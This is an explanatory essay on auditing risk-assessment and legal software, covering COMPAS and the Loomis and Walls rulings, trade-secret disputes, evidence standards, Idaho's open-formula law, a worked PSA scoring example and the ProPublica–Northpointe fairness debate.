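# Auditability requirements when AI systems inform judicial and legal decisions

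## What auditing means when software informs a legal decision

Courts, parole boards, benefit agencies and lawyers use software to score people, interpret evidence, calculate payments and draft legal text. In 2016 New York's parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high score from one such program, COMPAS. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs, but the company behind COMPAS keeps the weight of each input secret, so he couldn't work out from his own paperwork how much the mistake had affected his score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case in a 2017 New York Times article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

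In an audit, someone other than a system's operator examines whether the system worked as claimed, in one case or in general. A system is auditable if the records, access and documentation needed for an audit are available. Contestability is more demanding because it requires that an affected person can, in practice, find an error in a decision and get it corrected.

Rodríguez still managed a kind of audit. He had been in prison long enough to know prisoners with similar backgrounds who would show him their COMPAS results. In the part of Wexler's account that The Society Pages quotes, one of them matched him on everything except question 19, which suggested that this one answer had caused his high score. This was a black-box test, which feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs without seeing inside it. It was ingenious, but it depended on his having those contacts. Six years later,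 the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy around the parole board's version of COMPAS, in an op-ed that Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarises.

### Three kinds of system

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool, a formula that turns facts about a person into a score for their chance of reoffending or missing court. Most such tools use conventional statistics, though people often call them AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside got something close to a weighted sum. Benefit formulas are similar. Idaho set each disabled participant's annual care budget with a tool that consisted of weights, variables and a constant. Anyone with the numbers and a calculator could check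 such a formula, so audits are hard mainly because the formulas are kept secret.

Other software produces evidence about something that has already happened. Probabilistic genotyping programs estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a given person, and facial recognition programs propose a match for a face in a photograph. Testers can't check these outputs by waiting to see what happens, as they can (with some difficulty) for a prediction of reoffending, so they have to run the programs on samples whose source they already know. The programs are also far too large for anyone to reproduce their results with a calculator.

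Language models are AI systems trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt. In legal work they search for cases, summarise documents and draft. An auditor can check much of their output without access to the model, by looking up the cases a brief cites. Legal reasoning is harder to check because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. Courts are still adapting to these tools. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on the safe use of AI only on 24 November.

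The three can overlap. If a police officer asked a chatbot who committed a crime and repeated the answer on the witness stand, a research tool would become a source of evidence.

### What an auditor can ask for

Six things are worth asking for in an audit: the inputs, the rule and its weights, the source code, test results, a record of the run, and reasons for the individual result. Each exposes different errors.

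The inputs are the easiest to supply and probably the most useful to the person concerned, who can best tell whether an entry about their own arrests or family is false. But a list of inputs doesn't show whether a false entry changed the result.

For that the auditor needs the rule. A published description of COMPAS's score for violent reoffending runs roughly like this:

> score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

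Each w is a weight whose value the description doesn't give. In a sum of this form, an input error of Δx changes the score by w × Δx. Rodríguez knew Δx but couldn't calculate the effect on his score without w. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a rejoinder in the Harvard Data Science Review, raises the possibility that both ages first pass through undisclosed transformations, in which case even knowing the weights wouldn't be enough to recalculate the score. An auditor with the complete rule can recalculate a result and spot a factor that shouldn't count, but can't tell from the rule alone how well it predicts.

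Source code, the human-readable instructions from which developers build a program, matters when the program might differ from the description of the rule it carries out. A reviewer can find bugs in the code that no manual mentions, but most people can't review code themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) describes a defendant who asks how an algorithm works, receives tens of thousands of lines of code and still understands little about it. If the system learned from data, much of its behavior depends on the learned numbers, so an auditor needs those too, although reading them one by one is seldom informative.

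A validation study tests a tool's results against cases with a known true answer. It is the most direct evidence of whether the tool works, and testers can run one without access to the tool's inner workings. But the results are averages, so a tool with an excellent record can still be wrong about one person, for instance because a clerk typed in the wrong date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that very few published studies report calibration, meaning whether people with a predicted 10% risk go on to reoffend about 10% of the time.

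A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. With a good log and a copy of the version that ran, an auditor can run the case again and check whether the output is the same. Rerunning the case would reveal a swapped version or an altered input, but not a mistake the system makes every time.

Most people want the reasons for their individual result, which are also the easiest item to get wrong without anyone noticing. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, not just a plausible reason for it. A well-written explanation can help a person spot a false premise about themselves, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful. To check that, someone has to compare the explanation with the software's rule, or with how the output changes when the inputs change.

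### Legal grounds for asking

In the United States, the broadest legal ground for access is due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes life, liberty or property. Among other things, it bars judges from sentencing someone on materially inaccurate information. Villasenor and Foggo argue that a defendant who can see neither the data nor the algorithm cannot exercise that right. Courts decide how much procedure is required using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong result under existing procedures and the probable value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Villasenor and Foggo think the balance clearly favours access, because liberty is at stake and the added burden is modest compared with that of running a trial.

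Courts have ruled less uniformly. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* contrasts two decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*, while a Kansas appeals court ruled for a man who had seen only the cover page of his assessment.

A defendant has stronger means of challenging evidence at trial than at sentencing. The defence can demand documents, cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses and call its own experts. It can also ask for an admissibility hearing, at which a judge decides whether technical evidence is reliable enough to use. The protections of evidence law often don't apply at sentencing, which helps explain why lawyers challenge DNA software under the evidence rules and risk scores under due process.

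American judges mostly use one of two tests at such a hearing. The older one comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence. As quoted in LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*, the test requires a technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", so a judge can more or less decide by how many scientists in the field accept it.

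In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test in federal courts, though some states still use it, and told federal judges to examine reliability for themselves. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists the five *Daubert* factors:

- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could;
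- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

For an audit, asking about error rates is more useful than asking whether scientists accept a method. Scientists can accept a general method without anyone having examined the particular program that implements it, whereas a question about error rates leads to validation studies. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence also helps, because it requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. If a vendor does not provide information about its software, that can therefore hurt the party relying on it.

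Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but software output can reach a jury without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" and presents a facial recognition result with no idea how the system works. Its draft Rule 707 would hold such output to the same reliability standard as expert testimony, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain it. Under the explanatory note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and what records it keeps and deletes. They would also consider whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access. A system that nobody can explain would fail the standard in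 most cases, unless an expert could describe its training and establish a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

None of this is law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that this decision puts any version more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are getting closer to shelving the whole project.

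In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different fix. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to cover what an AI "told" them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay framework is surprisingly good at sorting statements a court should admit from ones it should exclude. That may be true, but the committee's draft has an advantage for auditing because judges can learn from it which records and tests to ask about.

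Agencies that cut a benefit have a separate duty to give reasons. In 2011 Idaho sent participants in its disability programme notices that stated a new budget but did not explain why it had fallen. The complaint alleged cuts of up to 42 percent, according to Courthouse News. The participants argued that the notices violated due process and the fair-hearing rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that paid for their care. According to Midpage's summary of the 2015 appeal, they won an injunction that restored the earlier level of services and barred reductions without adequate notice and a fair hearing.

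European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own personal data and, for certain fully automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. Members of the public can use freedom of information law without having a case of their own, but it mainly covers records that public bodies hold and commonly exempts trade secrets.

### Trade secrets and who gets to look

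A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential. This explains much of the vendors' resistance to disclosure, since a company that reveals its formula can lose the protection. The usual compromise is a protective order, in which a court lets named people inspect confidential material but forbids them to share it. Wexler reported that developers of criminal justice software often refuse disclosure even on those terms.

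Villasenor and Foggo see no reason for criminal courts to accept the refusal, since judges in patent suits routinely compel disclosure under such orders. They concede that inspection is expensive. In a patent case, the company may put its source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a dedicated room at its lawyers' offices, for weeks or months. Sometimes a member of the firm's staff sits next door whenever the other side's expert is there. Few criminal defendants can pay for that. Villasenor and Foggo suggest that advocacy organisations could, which seems workable for a flaw that affects everyone a tool has scored, but much less so for an error that affects only one defendant.

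Some audits avoid disputes over disclosing a tool's formula. To check whether the tool gives similar people different scores at different times, an auditor needs only a large set of its inputs and outputs.

Another argument for secrecy is that people who know a formula will game it. Villasenor and Foggo would reduce the risk by avoiding subjective inputs that are easy to manipulate. Taken far enough, that approach can also exclude efforts at rehabilitation. Louisiana's TIGER score, which affects who may seek parole, takes no account of them because it concentrates on factors that a prisoner can't change, ProPublica reported in 2025.

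Who receives the material also matters. Transparency to the public lets researchers and journalists look for patterns across many cases. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes an injunction that made the state open its Medicaid formulas to all residents, after the state had called the reasons for its benefit cuts trade secrets. Disclosure to a party gives the material to the person who knows the facts of the case. Idaho later tried to keep an assessment manual from the benefit recipients, arguing among other things that wide circulation could invalidate its new budget tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho denied the state's motion to the extent that it sought a protective order. Inspection by a court or an independent expert brings in someone who can read code but doesn't know whether the defendant really answered "yes" to question 19. A protective order may also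 forbid that person to discuss the details with the defendant.

Villasenor and Foggo treat auditability and transparency as separate requirements. They use "auditability" more narrowly than usual, to mean that someone has archived the information behind an assessment, and "transparency" to mean that the information can be accessed. A vendor could give every defendant access to its current code and still be unable to show what produced a score two years ago, if the program has changed since and nobody kept the earlier version. They therefore want a snapshot of the algorithm and its data from every assessment.

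## What defendants can see of a risk score

Keeping a copy of a risk tool helps defendants only if they are allowed to examine it. The best-known American ruling on how much they may see is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis sought a new sentencing hearing because he couldn't examine the formula behind his COMPAS scores. The court ruled against him but restricted how judges may use such scores.

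### What Loomis saw

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge's presentencing report had a COMPAS assessment attached. It showed his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars on a scale from one to ten, and all three were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his past behaviour under supervision and the risk assessment. His consecutive sentences totalled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

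The assessment also listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, which recorded 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He received no explanation of how the software turned the answers into scores. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS (now trading as equivant), treated the weights and the method as trade secrets.

Loomis made three due process claims. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that he was entitled to an individualized sentence, while COMPAS describes groups, and that COMPAS wrongly considered his sex.

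The court agreed with the group claim that the scores can identify a high-risk group but not a high-risk individual. It found this tolerable as long as the score was one of several considerations. Secrecy also complicated the gender claim, because the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it assessed men and women alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, but it didn't settle which description was right.

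Loomis based his accuracy claim on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis's situation was different because he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, he could check the 21 answers, and he could argue from other facts that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also since said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

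All seven justices upheld the use of the scores, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) noted, but they attached conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor may the scores settle whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge in writing that:

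- the company has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
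- the developers intended COMPAS for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote separately, partly to complain that the justices hadn't understood the software. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but the majority had, without giving a reason, turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy.

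### Whether the inputs are enough

The court's reasoning holds up for one purpose, which is finding factual errors in the inputs. If Loomis had really had nine arrests instead of 12, he could have pointed out the mistake, but he couldn't have worked out how it affected his score. The weighted sum in COMPAS gives only a raw score, as Rudin, Wang and Coker explain in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). The software then converts it into a number from one to ten by comparison with a reference population. A correction of three arrests could leave the final number unchanged or move it by several places.

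Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, had the kind of access that the Wisconsin court considered sufficient, but it did little to help him. Rudin and colleagues report that he noticed the wrong answer on his form only after the parole board had denied him parole, and according to Wexler's account in the AI Incident Database, he went back before the board the following year with the same faulty score. Rerunning the software with the corrected answer would have shown whether the error affected his score, without revealing any of the weights. The *Loomis* opinion doesn't give defendants a right to such a rerun.

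It's also doubtful that Loomis saw all the inputs. The court described the 21 questions as covering mostly fixed facts about criminal history, and said he could check the score only "to the extent" that it depended on his answers and public records. In the Florida version that Rudin and colleagues studied, the general and violent scores also use 12 questions about work and education, and the general score uses another ten about substance abuse. If Wisconsin's version worked the same way, a list confined to criminal history left out a good part of the calculation.

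The other half of the court's reasoning, that the judge had independent grounds, is weaker than it looks. It rests on a statement the judge made after Loomis challenged the sentence, and nobody can audit a judge's account of what they would have done without the score. The grounds also may not have been independent. The judge said that Loomis's record suggested a low chance of success under supervision and that the high scores "reinforced" this. But the court, citing Northpointe's guide, said that COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A score based largely on Loomis's record can't do much to confirm a judgment already based on that record. The judge, like Loomis, needed the weights to know how much new information the score added.

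Critics attacked the decision early. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process rights. The Wisconsin State Public Defender began its commentary by pointing out that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and would not disclose the algorithm.

The ruling has a decent defence, though. Loomis couldn't have learned from the weights whether the score was accurate. Validation studies address that, and two of the warnings the court required for judges concern gaps or doubts in those studies. Without the scores, judges would also have had to rely on their own intuitions, which come with no list of inputs. Rudin and colleagues, who criticise COMPAS, concede that a judge's thinking is a black box too. And some defendants benefit from a low score, since the court allowed judges to use COMPAS to find people they could safely keep out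 of prison.

This defence is weaker if a published formula could work as well as a secret one. Rudin and colleagues argue that it could, citing research in which simple published models, using little more than age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones. If they are right, Wisconsin could have had the benefits of a score without asking defendants to accept a secret formula.

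### A withheld assessment in Kansas

A year after *Loomis*, a Kansas appeals court vacated a sentence because the defendant hadn't seen his assessment. The two rulings are compatible, although people often treat them as conflicting.

*State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls*, a 2017 Kansas Court of Appeals case, involved a defendant who had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due to get probation. A questionnaire-based tool called the LSI-R rated Walls high-risk, so the judge placed him under community corrections instead of the court's own probation staff. Walls found the rating hard to believe because his record held only nonviolent misdemeanours and he had no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the completed assessment but got only the cover page, which showed scores for broad areas of his life. The judge refused to release the rest, reasoning that state law covered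 only "diagnostic" reports, which only medical professionals produce.

The appeals court held that the law entitled Walls's lawyer to the whole assessment as part of the presentence report. It also found a due process violation, because Walls had no chance to challenge information the judge was required to rely on. That requirement distinguishes the case from *Loomis*. Kansas law let a judge order supervision by community corrections only if the tool rated the person a moderate risk or higher, so the judge couldn't say the result would have been the same without the tool.

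Walls won access to the questions, his answers and the number of points for each. Loomis already had the questions and answers, so the points are the only thing Walls got that Loomis didn't. They could be very useful, because a defendant who has them can recalculate the total if the tool simply adds them up. But the court expressly excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls hadn't asked for any, so it didn't decide whether a defendant can demand a secret formula. The court also marked the opinion as not for publication, which limits its force as precedent.

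### A score that a defendant can recalculate

Defendants can see the complete formula for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for decisions about release before trial. The PSA uses nine facts about a person to produce separate scores from one to six for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for every answer and the tables that convert points into scores.

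Daniel, an invented defendant, is 30 and under arrest for shoplifting. His only earlier conviction is for a misdemeanour, he has no pending charges, and he has never been sentenced to jail or prison. Court records show that he missed a hearing 18 months ago and that the judge issued a warrant. He missed it because another county was holding him in jail on a charge that prosecutors later dropped. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing doesn't count if the person was in custody at the time.

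| Fact | Missing court: as recorded | Missing court: corrected | New arrest: as recorded | New arrest: corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 23 or older | not used | not used | 0 | 0 |
| No pending charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | no extra points | no extra points | 0 | 0 |
| No violent conviction | not used | not used | 0 | 0 |
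| Missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | 0 | not used | not used |
| No sentence to incarceration | not used | not used | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **1** |
| **Score (1 to 6)** | **4** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

The mistake raised Daniel's score for missing court from 2 to 4. It did not change his score for a new arrest, because one point and two points both convert to a 2. The violence flag stays off either way, since his conviction gives him one point and the flag needs four. His lawyer could explain this to a judge in a minute, and a prosecutor could check it just as fast.

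The weights alone wouldn't have been enough. Without the manual's definition of a missed hearing, Daniel would have remembered missing the hearing and accepted the two points. He also needs to know what the assessor entered. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) therefore requires every report to give the person's result on each of the nine factors as well as the scores. The same rules forbid assessors to calculate official scores by hand, so a lawyer can use their own calculation only to ask for a new official score. Assessors may use only administrative records, never what people say about themselves in interviews. This helps because either side can look up a court record, whereas an interviewer's impression is much harder to disprove.

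### Working out COMPAS from outside

The company behind COMPAS has published the general form of its formula, the names of the subscales the formula weighs (groups of answers, such as history of violence), and the questions that feed each subscale. This is more than its critics sometimes suggest, but the company does not disclose the weights or how answers combine into a subscale.

The company has also objected to the common description of COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article, equivant said that most of the 137 concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and are not used to predict risk. The list of subscales in Rudin and colleagues supports this, showing that each of the two reoffending scores uses 26 questions and two ages.

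The number of entries affects the chance of a mistake. If one entry in a hundred is wrong and errors are independent, a form with 137 entries has about a 75 percent chance of containing at least one error. The chance is about 25 percent for the 28 entries behind a single score, and about 9 percent for the nine factors of the PSA. So equivant's correction weakens the complaint that COMPAS is too complicated to fill in reliably, but it doesn't help anyone who has found an error work out its effect.

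Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the missing parts from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They began with people who had no earlier arrests and no known criminal history, who should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the published formula were right and each year of age counted the same, these scores plotted against age would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. For the violent score, the researchers estimated that each extra year lowers the raw score by about 0.205 up to the age of 22 and by 0.026 after 48, roughly an eighth as much.

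The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to explain what was left using criminal history. Several machine learning methods did this surprisingly badly. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends heavily on age and only weakly on criminal history. If so, a judge who took Loomis's high scores as confirmation of a long record may have misread them and would have had no way to notice.

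The researchers list most of the reconstruction's weak points. They had none of the answers on work, education or substance abuse, their criminal history data may not match what the county entered, and only the company can confirm whether they got the formula right. They also acknowledged in a later rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the software may transform ages before weighting them, in which case the curve might not contradict the documentation. Three researchers with thousands of scores and plenty of time could still recover only part of the formula, so a defendant with one score and a sentencing date has no realistic chance of reconstructing it.

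The same data contained some scores that looked much too low. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. By the published description, that should be impossible unless someone had entered his record wrongly or left it out, but Rudin and colleagues couldn't check. Defendants have no reason to complain about a score that is too low, so a right to challenge one's own score will rarely expose this kind of error. A prosecutor, a judge or an outside researcher has to find it, and they also need the formula.

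A risk score can be wrong because of a typing error even when its formula is public. Rudin and colleagues mention a California defendant who killed a bystander after a court released him before trial. Before the release, someone had mistyped his criminal history into the scoring system. The system was so simple that anyone could have caught the mistake, but only by comparing the form with his record.

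### Idaho's open-formula law

Idaho is the clearest case of a legislature going further than the Wisconsin court. Its statute on pretrial risk assessment tools, which FindLaw's *§ 19-1910. Pretrial risk assessment tools* reproduces, took effect in July 2019. It requires everything used to build or validate a tool, and continuing records of the tool's use and validation, to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a tool in a criminal case, or an expert witness has relied on one, the statute lets the parties review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. No builder or user may invoke trade secrets to keep the building and validation material out of a criminal or civil case.

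Rodríguez's problem would be unlikely to recur under the second provision, because "all calculations" must include how a wrong answer affects the score. The first provision helps people who have no case of their own, such as the researchers who had to guess how COMPAS worked.

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would also have required the state to validate a tool as free of bias before using it. The bill's sponsor, state representative Greg Chaney, writes in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019) that the biggest resistance came when it emerged that this requirement would eliminate the existing tools, because nobody could show them to be free of bias. Legislators dropped the requirement and kept the transparency rules, partly in the hope that researchers would then be able to measure the bias. That seems a sensible trade, though it left Idaho's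 courts free to keep using the tools in the meantime.

John Arnold, speaking for Arnold Ventures, backed the bill, although Chaney had expected the tools' owners to fight for their trade secrets. Arnold accepted that the bill might drive private companies out of the market and said that philanthropy should build the tools instead. That was easier for a foundation to say than for a company that depends on selling assessments, but it does answer the argument that nobody would develop risk tools without secrecy. The final version passed the Idaho Legislature with no votes against it.

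The law covers only tools that inform bail and release before trial, so it wouldn't have helped Loomis, who was challenging a sentence, or Rodríguez, who wanted parole. Sentencing and parole can matter at least as much. Louisiana's TIGER score determines who may seek parole, which comes close to the decisive role that the Wisconsin court ruled out for COMPAS at sentencing. Alexander, a prisoner in ProPublica's report on that score, left school in the fourth grade and can't read or write. Reporters mailed him questions, and another prisoner had to read them aloud and write down his replies. Even a fully published formula would be of little use to him unless someone went through it with him.

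Idaho's statute was still in the state code in 2026, as Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* shows, and the Idaho Supreme Court has added to it. Starting in January 2025, the court's *In Re* (2024) allows judges to consider only pretrial tools that the court has approved. The court approved two, the PSA and a tool from Virginia. Both must pass a validation study on local defendants by January 2030 and another every five years thereafter, or judges must stop using them.

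## Testing risk scores against outcomes

An outsider can test how well a risk score works without seeing its formula, by obtaining scores that a court or jail assigned a few years ago and comparing them with what the people scored did afterwards. Journalists tested the COMPAS risk score this way in 2016, the year the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the formula stay secret.

### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

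As US Attorney General, Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission didn't launch a study, so ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, ran one itself. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review of 19 tools, which found that most had been examined in only one or two American studies, often by the people who built the tool.

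The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a records request to the sheriff, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They sometimes matched a score to the wrong record because a name was misspelt or a date was wrong. They found such mismatches in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

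To test COMPAS risk scores, ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the period used in the developer's guide. It excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The main comparison included 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, labeled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
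| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Precision** | **63%** | **59%** |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher score. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. ProPublica concluded from these two rows that COMPAS was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly gave low scores to white defendants more often than to Black defendants.

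Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, started from precision, the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the company's reply that a high-risk label should mean the same thing whatever the person's race, and that with COMPAS it did. Other researchers checked calibration and found that Black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe's claim, with precision of 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones.

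So the two sides agreed on the facts but were answering different questions. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high score anyway. Precision is more useful to a judge looking at a high score, because it measures how likely a person with that score is to reoffend.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova's paper shows that when one group reoffends more often than the other, no tool can satisfy both sides unless the tool makes no mistakes. The three-step proof uses p for a group's reoffending rate (its base rate), PPV for the precision and FNR for the miss rate.

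1. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool flags all of them except those it misses, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and 1 − PPV are wrong, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. All the wrong flags fall on the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate, FPR.

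> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and miss rate for two groups but the base rate p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, a tool might have a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
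| All flags (60% are correct) | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **about 27%** |

To lower the first group's false positive rate to 27 percent without losing precision, the tool would have to flag only 40 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 60 percent. The groups would then have equal false positive rates but unequal miss rates.

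In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once precision was about equal. With ProPublica's counts in the formula, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the white rate, but the actual ratio was 1.91. Most of the remainder comes from the tool flagging 72 percent of Black reoffenders but only 52 percent of white ones. Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a threefold difference.

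Some philosophers and statisticians think false positive rates are the wrong thing to compare. *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* (2020) argues for this view, and there is a decent case for it. If police started arresting many people from one group who were very unlikely to reoffend, that group's false positive rate would drop, even though the tool and everyone's existing scores stayed the same.

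The false positive rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended get high scores, so a gap between groups shows which group bears more of these mistakes. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone with a high score gets a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between the two penalties times the gap between the false positive rates. If a high score added ten months, then at Broward's rates Black defendants who would not have reoffended would receive penalties about two months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. If a high score brought drug treatment and a support worker instead, the same imbalance might benefit them. Which measure to use therefore depends on what the court does with the score.

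A legal requirement to audit a tool for bias has to specify how bias is measured, or the vendor can choose a measure that the tool passes. It should also specify the score cutoff, the outcome and the follow-up period. The effectiveness of the requirement that Idaho's legislators dropped, that a tool be free of bias, would have depended on how it defined bias.

Validation studies most often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73. ProPublica found an AUC of 0.64 for COMPAS using its low, medium and high categories, and Northpointe's own study found 0.68. The AUC is a limited test because it depends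 only on the order of the scores. If a vendor added two points to every Black defendant's score, the AUC within each racial group would stay the same.

### What the outcomes leave out

Unlike someone testing DNA software, an auditor of risk scores has to rely on the outcomes that courts and police have produced. Some outcomes are missing. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

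Suppose 100 defendants each score 9 out of 10. The judge releases 30, and police later arrest 12 of them. The reoffending rate among those released is 40 percent. For all 100, it could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the other 70 would have reoffended, to 82 percent, if all of them would have.

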